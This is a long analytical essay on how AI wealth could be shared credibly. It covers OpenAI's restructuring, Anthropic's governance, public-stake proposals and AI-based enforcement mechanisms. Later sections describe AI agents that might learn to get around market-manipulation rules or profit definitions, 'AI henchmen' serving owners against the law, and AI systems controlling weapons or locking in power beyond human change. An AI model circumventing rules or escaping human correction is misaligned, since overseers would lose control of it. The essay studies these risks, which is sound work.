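Whether this was a good trade depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose, for illustration, that the caps would have let investors and employees take $1 trillion in total. The comparison leaves out the nonprofit's earlier 2 percent, the possible extra shares and any later dilution.

| Total value to divide | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the equity |
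|---|---|---|
| $1.2 trillion | $0.2 trillion | $0.31 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The Foundation does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI is merely very successful, and it no longer has to wait for investors to reach their caps. It does much worse in the extreme case the caps were designed for. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company.

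The cap lasted about six and a half years. The standard in the worked example is an annual risk of failure of no more than 1.4 percent, and a cap that just met it would have had about a 9 percent chance of ending so soon. This is only one case, and the nonprofit at least received shares in return. Still, insiders renegotiated the promise as the sums at stake grew, which is when a commitment device matters most.

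Owning shares does not guarantee that the public receives much money either. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation made about $41 million in grants during 2025, or about 0.025 percent of its year-end holdings. The restructuring finished only in October, and the Foundation has announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health and protection against AI risks. But as with Alaska's dividend, the people in charge decide how much to pay out.

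### What the attorneys general protected

OpenAI could not restructure entirely as it pleased, because state officials supervise nonprofits. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's as "all of humanity". OpenAI has its headquarters in California, where the attorney general supervises charitable assets.

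OpenAI first proposed a structure in which its nonprofit would no longer oversee the business. After the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, objected, it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. The nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of an AI system.

OpenAI also signed an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) that an outsider can enforce. A court in San Francisco would hear any dispute, and neither side can end the agreement alone. OpenAI's nonprofit must give at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission, a change of control or the loss of its right to appoint directors. This gives the attorney general time to object, but not an automatic veto.

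Neither state required OpenAI to restore the cap, pay the public a fixed share of profits or make the Foundation give away a minimum amount each year. Their conditions concern the company's mission, its safety and who controls it. The strongest legal protection therefore covers the nonprofit's authority, and its board decides how much money reaches the public.

The nonprofit keeps that authority only while it holds a special class of shares, which its own board can decide to give up. The states required only two of the nonprofit's directors to stay off the company's board. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory," saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

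Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, brought a private lawsuit to challenge its move away from its nonprofit origins. The $150 billion claim failed in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Most of the people OpenAI promises to benefit have neither his enormous wealth nor his personal history with the organisation.

The attorneys general were therefore the public's main protection, and voters elect them in both states. In a country without meaningful elections, the elite would choose the official responsible for holding companies to their promises. That official could also release a company from an agreement like California's, which the two sides can end by mutual consent.

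### Anthropic's trust and its founders' pledges

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, has a different safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust could restrain managers who put profit ahead of the company's public purpose, but it does not entitle anyone outside the company to a share of the profits.

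Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on 26 October, shortly before its shares began trading in November. The filing shows how much power the founders would keep. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. If enough founders leave, the trust will run the company.

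The trust is therefore more like a charter, which insiders can amend, than a contract that outsiders can enforce. One advantage is that investors who bought shares in November cannot easily force the company to abandon its public purpose for higher returns. But founders and employees can overrule the trust without a vote by citizens, and because they own shares too, they also stand to gain if the company puts profit first.

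Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in the January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that all the company's co-founders had separately pledged to donate 80 percent of their own wealth. This is a higher rate than the Windfall Clause would impose at any level of profit, but it applies to a much smaller base. If the founders together owned a tenth of the company, for example, their pledges would cover 8 percent of its value.

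A public statement of this kind does not give any particular charity a right to the money. O'Keefe and colleagues describe two existing models. Billionaires who sign the Giving Pledge say they will donate more than half of their wealth, but the pledge is not binding. Entrepreneurs who join the Founders Pledge make a binding commitment to donate part of what they earn when they sell their shares. Anthropic's founders could make their promises more secure by signing similar binding agreements with charities.

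They could also hand over shares immediately, which would be easier to value and sell now that the company is public. A completed gift, like a completed land reform in South Korea or Taiwan, does not depend on the giver's future intentions. But the farmers in those countries received the land themselves. A founder who gives shares to a foundation and helps run it can no longer take the money back but can still decide who benefits from it.

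## Would a public stake in AI companies be harder to take back?

Several American proposals from 2026 would give the public shares in AI companies. Citizens who doubt an elite's word have a reason to prefer shares to a promise of future payments, because the transfer happens at the start. An elite can break the promise by not paying, but to undo a transfer of shares it has to openly take property from the people who own it.

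Shares also avoid a difficulty that Forethought raises about promising future wealth. Escrow, in which a third party holds money until both sides of a deal have done their part, cannot hold wealth that does not exist yet. But an owner can hand over shares today, before the company has earned most of the profits they will represent.

In the threat-of-revolution model, a completed transfer lowers the elite's share of income, θ. In the worked example, once that share falls from 55 to 45 percent, citizens have nothing to gain from a revolution that would destroy 45 percent of output. The elite does not have to choose to pay again each year, so it matters less that citizens are no longer mobilized.

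A public stake is harder to take back only if the elite gives up control of the shares. An elite that gives shares to a government it controls can later sell them or spend the income without expropriating anyone. Even when citizens own the shares outright, the people who run the company can make the shares worth much less.

### What a 5 percent stake secures

A share entitles its owner to a fraction of whatever the company pays out. The company can reduce that fraction by issuing more shares, which is called dilution. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and has a billion shares, each worth $1,000. The public owns 50 million of them, or 5 percent.

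| What the company does | Public's share of the company | Value of the public's stake |
|---|---|---|
| Issues no new shares | 5% | $50 billion |
| Sells a billion new shares to investors at $1,000 each | 2.5% | $50 billion |
| Sells a billion new shares to its controlling owners at $100 each | 2.5% | $27.5 billion |

Selling new shares at a fair price halves the public's percentage stake without reducing its value, because the sale brings in another trillion dollars for the company. The cheap sale brings in only $100 billion, so each share is worth $550 afterwards. If the controlling owners held all the other old shares, they would gain $22.5 billion, all of it at the public's expense.

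Slow dilution has the same effect on citizens as an unreliable promise. Payments that shrank by 1 percent a year would be worth as much as payments with a 1 percent risk each year of ending permanently. If dilution reduced payments by 3 percent a year, citizens would lose about a fifth of the stake's value to them, using the discount factor of 0.9 from the worked example.

A company also does not have to pay dividends. Its directors can reinvest the profits for decades, and the public can then raise cash only by selling shares. The controlling owners can also shift profits to another firm they own by having the AI company sell it services cheaply. If this moved $60 billion of a $100 billion profit, the public's 5 percent claim would fall from $5 billion to $2 billion.

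Votes would help only if the public had enough of them. Microsoft received about 27 percent of OpenAI in the 2025 restructuring, but the nonprofit kept control (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*). A public holder with 5 percent, or with non-voting shares, would have to rely on legal protections. Courts in many countries let small shareholders sue over sales like the one in the table, and a contract can require the company to give them new shares whenever it issues any. Both protections need a court that will rule against the controlling owners.

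Even if it could never be taken back, a 5 percent stake would be too small for the bargain in the worked example, where citizens need a gain equal to 10 percent of total income. If all the elite's income came from AI companies, and the companies paid out every dollar of profit, a 5 percent stake divided equally would bring citizens about 2.5 percent of total income. A 50 percent stake would be enough once AI profits reached about 22 percent of total income.

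### The offers from companies and the White House

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a public wealth fund that would hold assets on behalf of all citizens, one of several policy ideas the company calls "intentionally early and exploratory". According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, the fund could invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI did not specify where the initial money would come from.

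Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier suggested that large companies pay 2.5 percent of their market value each year in shares. A fund that kept them all would own about 22 percent of each company after ten years and 40 percent after twenty. The yearly payments would offset a good deal of dilution, but citizens would have to trust future governments to keep collecting them.

The offer that Altman reportedly discussed with the Trump administration in 2026 is smaller. OpenAI and other leading AI developers would each give the government a 5 percent stake. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* names Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Tom's Hardware values OpenAI's stake at about $42.6 billion, based on its March valuation of $852 billion. The Fulcrum estimates that similar gifts from the large AI-related companies, including Microsoft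 and Nvidia, would bring the total to around $800 billion.

President Trump ordered plans for a national wealth fund in February 2025. In June 2026 he said he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public", and promised that the public would become "very rich" (Zuckerman, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, 2026). He has discussed voluntary stakes, according to Axios (*Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*, 2026).

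None of this had produced firm terms by the summer. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary and said a deal would probably need an act of Congress. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported little progress on Trump's wealth fund. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) found that no details of the White House discussions were public as of July. No agreement appears to have followed by early December.

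Anthropic included state-owned sovereign wealth funds in a list of ideas for a future with dramatic job losses, but said that the list did not necessarily represent its own positions. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill on AI wealth therefore overstates Anthropic's commitment when it says the company proposed such a fund. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic itself recommends that, in a scenario with 5 percent unemployment, existing capital accounts, which hold investments for individuals, be opened to more people and a wider range of assets.

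### Sanders's 50 percent levy

Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), introduced in the Senate on 18 June, goes much further. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics or large AI models. Each would have to issue enough new shares to give a public fund half of the company, so a company with 100 shares would issue another 100.

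The drafters anticipated some of the ways a company could weaken the fund's stake. Whenever a company issued new shares, including those for staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number. The fund would receive half of every class of share, so a company could not give it only non-voting shares. Companies would have to separate their AI business from their other businesses within 90 days. A company that moved abroad but was still run mainly from the United States could not easily avoid these rules.

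The separation rules limit what companies can own, but they do not clearly stop one wealthy person from owning both an AI company and the drug company that buys its services cheaply. The rule on classes of share would be hard to apply to the special share that gives Anthropic's founders their voting majority, since the fund could not receive a matching share that also carried a majority.

The payments are less certain than the ownership. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's average market value each year, minus running costs, on direct payments and on needs such as health care, education and housing. Congress would still have to approve the spending and decide how to divide it, much as Alaska's legislature does with the state's dividend.

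It is also unclear where the cash would come from. Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimated that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, so 5 percent would be $350 billion a year. Under the bill, no payment can require the fund to sell shares. Because the fund would own only half of the AI companies' stock, they would have to pay $700 billion a year in dividends for it to receive the full amount. Many of them still spend far more than they earn. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* cites an expected 2026 loss of roughly $14 billion at OpenAI alone.

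The table compares the proposals as if each fund paid out 5 percent of its value a year, split equally among about 342 million Americans.

| Stake | Estimated value | Value per person | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 |
| 5% of the large AI-related companies | $800 billion | $2,340 | $117 |
| 50% under the Sanders bill | $7 trillion | $20,500 | $1,020 |

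American output per person is roughly $90,000 a year, so the gain citizens need in the worked example would be about $10,000 each. Even the Sanders payment is only a tenth of that. It would be enough if a revolution would destroy about 54 percent of output, rather than the 45 percent in the example. All the payments would grow with the value of AI companies, which is an advantage over a fixed sum, but they would shrink if the AI boom ended in a crash.

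The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) showed it still in committee in August. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge the levy as unconstitutional.

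That challenge would pose a problem for anyone who wanted the transfer to last. If Congress can take half of a company's shares with an ordinary law, a later Congress can presumably return them with another. A constitutional rule strict enough to block the return might also block the taking. Voluntary gifts avoid this problem, but companies have offered a tenth as much.

### Who should hold the shares?

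A stake held by the government of the day is the easiest to take back. Ministers can sell the shares to pay for a tax cut or give the voting rights to political allies. Such a stake adds almost nothing to an elite's ordinary promise to its citizens, because the elite would still decide every year what to do with the income.

An independent fund gives politicians less direct control over the money. Under the Sanders bill, seven commissioners would vote the public's shares and choose as many directors of each company as those shares allowed. They would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But the president would appoint them, with the Senate's consent, from lists written by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House. A party that controlled the White House and both chambers would therefore write the lists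 and choose from them, though no more than four commissioners could belong to it.

Canada's public pension fund has stronger protection. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, notes that the fund's board appoints the managers and sets investment policy, and that changing the law behind the fund requires broad agreement among the provinces and the federal government. The agreement requirement works because the provinces have their own governments, which can refuse. A single elite that controlled all of these governments could rewrite the fund's rules whenever it liked.

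The third possibility is to give shares to citizens individually. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reports that Trump administration officials discussed putting AI shares into "Trump Accounts", a new kind of personal investment account. To take those shares back, an elite would have to take them from millions of people, each of whom would know about the loss. That would strongly deter a seizure but might not prevent one. In 2008 Argentina's government, with congressional approval, took over more than $20 billion in workers' private pension accounts.

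Russia's experience in the 1990s shows that the public could lose its stake without anyone seizing the shares. From October 1992 the government gave every citizen, children included, a voucher with a face value of 10,000 rubles. People could exchange it for shares in a state enterprise, put it into an investment fund or sell it. Anatoly Chubais, who ran the programme, predicted that a voucher would one day be worth two Volga cars.

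Prices rose more than twentyfold that year, and savings were becoming worthless. Few people could judge what a factory or an oil field might earn, and many needed money for food. Most people sold their vouchers for about $4 to $20 each, often to street dealers. Even at $20 each, all the vouchers together were worth only about $3 billion, though they were a claim on a large part of Russian industry. Many of the investment funds collapsed or paid their investors nothing. Enterprise managers and well-financed buyers ended up with much of the property. Soon afterward, in a separate scheme, the state handed some of the most valuable companies to politically connected bankers.

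A ban on selling would prevent a repeat of this. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that a government giving people capital could limit how much of it they sell. But a ban would also make it more harmful for the company to withhold dividends, because shares that can't be sold and pay no dividends are worth nothing to their owner. Citizens would need both a limit on sales and a guaranteed payout, which is again a promise about the future.

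### Whose interests would the stake change?

OpenAI presents a public stake as a way to share the gains from AI. If people own part of the companies, they benefit when AI succeeds, even if it takes their jobs. The elite gains too, because citizens with shares have more to lose from a revolt that wrecks the companies.

Critics see a public stake as a way for companies to gain protection from the government. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that OpenAI's offer of a stake looked like a "political move" to win favour with the administration. OpenAI made the offer while the White House was deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models. In a possible precedent, Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign but stopped once the administration took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker, according to Engadget. The timing of OpenAI's offer does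 not prove what Altman wants, and the Council on Foreign Relations discusses several possible motives in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*.

Owning a stake in AI companies would change the government's incentives, whatever its motive for taking one. Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that the government buys from AI companies, taxes them and investigates them, and argues that it could not stay neutral as an owner (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, warns that the government would tend to protect the established companies it partly owned. On the left, Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues that public ownership would make corporate influence on government more likely. It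 cites Norway's wealth fund, whose large holdings in oil companies do not seem to have made those companies greener.

The Sanders bill tries to avoid this by giving the commissioners goals other than profit, including worker welfare and public safety. It would also protect the directors they chose from lawsuits for putting those goals first. With half of the votes, they could block decisions, which Norway's fund usually cannot do with its small stakes. But the bill would give the government ten times as much to lose as the 5 percent plan. If a safety rule cut the value of AI companies by $1 trillion, the public stake would lose $500 billion under the bill and $50 billion under the 5 percent plan.

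At a 5 percent payout, either loss would cost each person about $73 a year under the bill and $7 under the smaller plan, which gives voters little reason to oppose a rule that might prevent a disaster. Officials who used the money to balance a budget would have more reason to oppose it. The worry about political protection is therefore more serious when the government holds the shares and spends the income than when citizens receive it directly.

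### What the owner's rights depend on

All these American proposals assume that democracy continues. Congress would create the fund, courts would hear complaints about dilution, and voters could punish a government that raided the public's shares. If the proposals worked, that would be good evidence that a democracy can share AI wealth through ownership, but weak evidence that an elite would keep sharing it once it no longer faced real elections. That elite could choose the commissioners, appoint the judges and run the register of who owns what.

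The Russian oil company Yukos shows what can happen to owners without that protection. In the late 1990s, its controlling shareholders bought oil from Yukos's subsidiaries far below the market price and took steps to dilute the subsidiaries' other investors by issuing huge numbers of new shares. From 2003, the state imprisoned Yukos's main owner, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, presented the company with tax bills of more than $20 billion and auctioned its largest production unit, which a state oil company soon owned. The government said it was only collecting taxes. Yukos's former majority shareholders could afford the best international lawyers and won an award of about $50 billion from a tribunal in The Hague in 2014, but a decade later they had collected little of it.

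## Could AI systems enforce an agreement against their owners?

Yukos's former owners won their case but could not collect, because the state that had broken up their company also controlled the courts, the police and the oil fields. Citizens with a claim on an elite's wealth would have even fewer ways to enforce it. Some writers hope that AI could enforce such claims by continuing to pay citizens even when its owners order it to stop.

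The table lists four mechanisms that might let AI systems enforce an agreement against their owners. Most of the writing about them concerns deals between states, companies or AI systems, so applying them to a deal between an elite and its citizens takes the arguments beyond their original scope.

| Mechanism | What it controls | What it must observe | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment code that runs automatically | Assets that the owner has already handed over | The figures that set the payment, such as profits | Whoever runs the network, holds a master key or controls the real assets |
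| AI agents that refuse to break a law or contract | The work those agents do | Their orders, the facts and the legal text | Whoever can retrain or replace the agents, or change the text |
| Systems that penalise their own side | Something the promiser would hate to lose | Whether the promiser has cheated | The promiser, if it can disable the system before cheating |
| A jointly built enforcer | Enough force or wealth to punish either side | The conduct of both sides | Its builders acting together, or anyone who captures it |

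### Payment code that runs automatically

A smart contract is a program that holds digital assets and transfers them when certain conditions are met. It usually runs on a blockchain, a record that many separate computers keep and check so that no single operator can alter it. An elite could transfer shares or currency to such a program. Once a year, the program would read the AI companies' profit figure, calculate the citizens' portion and send an equal amount to everyone on a register. An elite that had kept no key to the program could not stop a payment by giving an order, because no official would be making the payment.

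But the program cannot inspect a company's books. It depends on an outside source, called an oracle, to supply the profit figure, so whoever controls the oracle can determine the payment. If the company's accountants reported no profit, the citizens would get nothing, even though the code had run as written. A program can also be exploited when its data is accurate. In October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency exchange, after driving up the price of a thinly traded token. The exchange's data feeds correctly reported the inflated price, and its program let him borrow against it.

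The code must also keep control of the asset. A program can fully control a currency that exists only on the blockchain, but a token that represents something elsewhere depends on whoever holds the real thing. Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, holds the dollars and other reserves that back its tokens and can freeze any token. It froze about $75,000 worth in August 2022, after the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where payments come from. A token for a share in a data centre would be weaker still, since an elite could keep running the data centre and ignore the token.

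Even where the asset exists only on the blockchain, the people who run the network can overrule the code. The DAO was an investment fund on Ethereum, a large blockchain. In the spring of 2016 it raised about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency, from thousands of investors. It had no managers, and its terms gave the code priority over any description of what it was supposed to do. On 17 June an attacker exploited a flaw in the program, which paid out withdrawals before it updated the balance. The attacker repeated a request before the update, withdrew the same money many times, and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million.

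The fund's rules kept the stolen ether in a separate account for about four weeks before the attacker could spend it. In that time, Ethereum's developers wrote new software for the network to move the ether to a program that would refund the investors. In a hasty poll weighted by holdings, 87 percent of the votes favoured the change, but holders of only about 5.5 percent of all ether took part. Most of the network switched to the new software on 20 July, and the investors could reclaim their money. A minority kept running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker still had the ether.

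An elite might struggle to win over so many independent operators. But it might not need their support if it could order banks and shops to recognise only its own version of the record, on which the payments had stopped. Citizens could keep the old version running, as the dissenters did in 2016, but banks and shops would not accept its tokens.

The override also saved the investors from losing their money to a programming error. A wealth-sharing program that nobody could change would expose a whole population to the same risk.

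Leskelä argues in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that simple automatic devices can be credible because outsiders can understand them, but probably cannot represent most agreements people would want to make. A clever party can also cheat without touching the device by arranging its surroundings. An AI system that could read an agreement in ordinary language might recognise such tricks.

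### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

An AI agent here means a system that can do anything a human expert can do in front of a computer. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that such agents should be loyal to their owners only within the law. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would do their owner more harm than good. A henchman in charge of an elite's finances would recreate the original commitment problem, because it would pay the citizens only while they were a threat to the elite.

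A law-following agent would refuse an order to stop legally required payments. Its developers would train it to be strongly motivated to obey the law in general, rather than program in each law separately. The agent would find the relevant rules, reason about them and consult a lawyer in hard cases, though it could still take some legal risk. OpenAI's published rules already require its models to comply with applicable laws.

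The proposal matters most for governments, because officials are often immune from lawsuits. Human officials still have reason to fear prison or disgrace. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that an AI agent designed only to do what its owner intends would by default lack those fears, so its design would have to compensate for their absence.

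Early writing on law-following AI used a toy problem to show how such AI could support a deal to share wealth. Two firms, X and Y, lead the race to build AGI. Both would like to adopt common safety measures and split the profits, so that neither has to rush. But X worries that Y will build an AI agent to maximise the value of Y's shares. That agent could create a second agent that secretly earns money and posts cheques directly to Y's shareholders. Because the money might never pass through Y, X would struggle to claim a share even if it discovered the scheme. Y's agent might also corrupt the courts. These risks make X unlikely to sign.

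The proposed solution is a contract with these terms:

- Every sufficiently advanced agent that either firm trains, uses, deploys or benefits from must be law-following.
- A neutral third party, sworn to secrecy, may inspect the agents and how the firms develop them.
- Each firm instructs its agents to assume that the agreement binds them.
- Each firm generally makes all its agents give full effect to the agreement.
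- In a legal dispute, neither firm may gain an advantage from AI unless the other has free and equal access to the same technology.
- Wherever the wording is ambiguous, the reading that puts more limits on the agents and their owners prevails.

The words "benefits from" would cover the second agent in the example, even if Y denied any connection to it. The contract would still have loopholes, but it would give X much more assurance than an ordinary promise.

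Unlike citizens, X has its own AI and lawyers, and it can stop keeping its side of the bargain if Y cheats. The term on equal access would require much more in an agreement between an elite and its citizens, because the elite would have to lend the public AI as good as its own in every dispute over the money.

A bigger difference is that an elite, unlike Y, can rewrite the law. Law-following agents are supposed to keep up with changes in the law, so if the elite's legislature repealed the payments, the agents could stop making them without breaking any rule. They might also help enforce a new ban on protests. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues say that law has an important advantage over moral principles as a guide for AI because democratic laws are more legitimate. The law would lose that advantage in a country where citizens had given up the vote for money.

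Even if the law never changed, the agents would have to choose how to apply it. Participants in the 2025 workshop asked whether an AI should follow a law's literal text or its purpose, and how it should settle trade-offs between groups such as consumers and companies. In a wealth-sharing agreement, such choices could decide how much people received. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that laws written for people may be inadequate for AI systems that act at superhuman speed or scale. For instance, large numbers of agents might learn to get around rules against market manipulation. They could also learn to get around a definition of profit that worked for human accountants.

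### Tying the agents to one agreed text

One possible fix is to bind the agents to an agreement that the elite cannot amend alone. *Treaty-Following AI* develops this idea for states, whose agents would normally follow orders but would refuse to violate a chosen treaty. It is partly motivated by the concern that countries that lag in AI, like the citizens here, may doubt a promise to share the benefits, because the leading country could break it once it was far ahead.

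Before accepting a goal or taking an action, such an agent could go through these steps:

1. Look for anything in the goal or plan that might breach the treaty.
2. Find the relevant provision and work out what it could plausibly mean.
3. If the text is unclear, consult other applicable law or the rulings of an arbitration body named in the treaty, and rank the possible readings.
4. Estimate whether the risk of a breach is within the level that the treaty allows.
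5. Refuse if the risk is too high. Otherwise, go ahead or weigh other costs and benefits.

Because AI can search long documents quickly, the treaty could be far more detailed than human officials could manage. It could include rules that apply only if a certain technology appears, which would help with unforeseen events, though somebody would still have to foresee the technology. The treaty would also have to cover enough AI agents. If it bound only those in the finance ministry, the government could give the forbidden task to agents in another department.

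AI agents that only refuse to do wrong might not prevent a default, since an elite could withhold payments without needing any agent to steal the money. *Treaty-Following AI* allows for treaties that compel actions as well as forbid them. A wealth-sharing agreement could go further and require the agents that run the treasury to refuse all other spending while a payment is overdue. An elite that relied on those agents to pay its soldiers would then have a reason not to default, because the soldiers would go unpaid.

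An owner could still turn the AI systems off. *Treaty-Following AI* raises the hope of "nearly irrevocable" commitments to share the benefits of AI, but it also says that states will, or should, keep the ability to halt their agents immediately. It leaves open how a state could withdraw from the treaty. These gaps may be tolerable between states, because a country that pulls out can expect the other side to stop complying too. Citizens who had already given up their power could not respond in the same way.

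### Systems that penalise their own side

Even an elite that could replace its agents could make defaulting harmful to itself by giving an AI system control of something valuable and telling it to act if the payments stopped. Forethought suggests that rival powers could each install AI-controlled systems able to damage their own side if it broke a deal. The closest precedent is the Soviet "Dead Hand", which was meant to launch a nuclear counterattack even if the country's leaders were dead. An AI version could respond to a small breach with a small penalty.

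The penalty has to cost the elite more than it would save by cheating. In the worked example, a perfect device takes 28 percent of the elite's income, so a penalty that was certain to follow a breach would have to take at least that much permanently. If the system had only an even chance of detecting the breach and acting, the penalty would have to double to about 57 percent. If the chance were below 28 percent, even losing all its income would not deter an elite that cared only about its average income.

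What happens to the forfeited wealth also matters in an agreement between an elite and its citizens. A country can damage its own industry without hurting its rival, but citizens share an economy with the elite, so a system that wrecked the data centres would destroy the source of the citizens' payments. The elite might therefore cheat in the hope that the public would beg the system not to act. Giving the assets to the citizens would avoid this problem, but it would also give them a reason to report breaches that had not happened.

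False alarms are a danger in any case. Leskelä points out that things such as unusual weather have nearly caused nuclear launches by mistake. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on high clouds for American missiles, and an officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. A bank failure that delayed the citizens' payments for a week could look like a breach of the agreement. Human review would reduce the danger, but the reviewer could also excuse a real breach.

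The elite would presumably try to disable the system before stopping payments. The system would therefore have to treat tampering as a breach and be able to respond before the tampering succeeded. This is hard to arrange when the elite owns and guards the building where the system runs and controls its power supply.

An elite could also try to make its promise credible by putting someone with different goals in charge. Economists call this strategic delegation. A company might hire a manager whose only task is to keep it in a market, so that rivals know he will fight a price war the owners would rather avoid. Leskelä notes that the owners must already have a credible way to commit the delegate to those goals. An AI treasurer whose real goal was to pay the citizens would reassure them only if the elite could not quietly replace it.

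### An enforcer that both sides build

An enforcer that neither side owned would avoid that weakness. Forethought describes an impartial military, created jointly by the United States and China, that is strong enough to deter either from breaking a deal and is run by AI systems bound to the deal's terms. With human commanders, such a force would be too dangerous to create, because anyone who captured it could dominate everyone else. Forethought argues that if the two countries designed the AI together, its motives could in principle be easy to verify and impossible to tamper with.

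Leskelä considers a milder version, an arbitrator that only checks whether each party means to keep its promises. It would need much more computing power than any of the parties, and would have to grow as they did. It might cost more than the deals were worth. If several parties of similar ability built the arbitrator together, each could be fairly confident that no other had secretly biased it.

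Citizens could not match the elite's ability to build an enforcer, because the elite would employ most of the engineers and own most of the chips and power stations. An enforcer built by the elite's employees would be joint in name only. The citizens could ask a foreign government or a rival company to build it with the elite, but that outsider would need a lasting reason to care about the citizens. In Chad, the World Bank turned out to lack either such a reason or the means to act on it once the oil was flowing.

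### Could AI keep an agreement indefinitely?

People age, change their minds and hand their institutions to successors who may want something different. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AI could avoid these problems and pursue a set of goals for millions of years, perhaps trillions. Lock-in here means making a state of affairs so stable that later generations cannot change it. The paper also suggests that AI systems built to serve a compromise could solve commitment problems between nations.

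The first step is to preserve what the agreement means. A written contract cannot answer every later question, but an AI system could discuss difficult cases at length with the people who signed it. Operators could then store the system and start a copy to interpret the agreement whenever a dispute arose. Standard error correction would keep the copies identical, and storing them in many places would protect them from local disasters.

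Next, the institution has to stop its working systems from changing their goals as they learn. It could reset them often to an earlier state, have other systems supervise them, and put important decisions to a vote among several copies. If each copy had a 1 percent chance of going wrong on a decision, and the failures were independent, a majority of five copies would go wrong about once in 100,000 decisions. But copies of the same system may share a flaw that could make all five fail together.

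Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. Forethought argues that most regimes that fell to coups or revolutions either lost the support of people they relied on or faced opponents strong enough to beat them. A regime whose AI systems did all its essential work would not rely on people who could withdraw their support, and enough military power could protect it from its opponents.

Forethought is more confident about storing information and resisting attack than about giving AI the intended goals and keeping them stable. It argues that all this is feasible but doesn't claim that it is likely.

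Citizens would need the agreement to last much less than a million years, since even in the worked example they would accept a small risk of failure. But the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* depends on an institution whose uncontested military and economic dominance lets it defend itself against everyone else. A payment system guarded by the elite's own soldiers would have perfect memory but no means of defending itself.

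In a more recent, openly speculative argument, AI enforcers have that power. Rival states fight wars partly because they cannot trust each other to keep a settlement that both would prefer. An AI in control of weapons could perhaps guarantee that it would follow the same rules indefinitely, which no human institution can do. Leaders might accept this because they would already rely on AI to run their armies. Each successful deal would make the next easier, until the states had permanently given up control of all their military force.

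This argument comes with a warning that such a settlement would serve whoever held power at the time. If the AI systems were loyal to political leaders rather than to their countries, the leaders of the major powers could take everyone else's wealth and make this permanent. Elites could also use the technology to enforce agreements with each other at their citizens' expense. These agreements may well come before any with citizens, because elites would have the AI and the armies to bargain with.

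### Who can change the agreement?

Every mechanism so far depends on who can amend it. If the elite can change the code, retrain the agents or shut down the system that enforces the promise, the promise does not bind them. AI might make the payments more efficient without making the promise to pay more credible.

If the elite cannot change the AI system, it has given up power. In the threat-of-revolution model, extending the vote transfers only the power to set the tax. A perfect device also takes that power from the elite, but the tax is then set by a fixed rule instead of a majority. The elite chooses the rule at the start, and so gets a lower tax, but after that it has no more control over the tax than it would under democracy. The model leaves out the political power that the elite keeps, such as command of the army and the right to make other laws.

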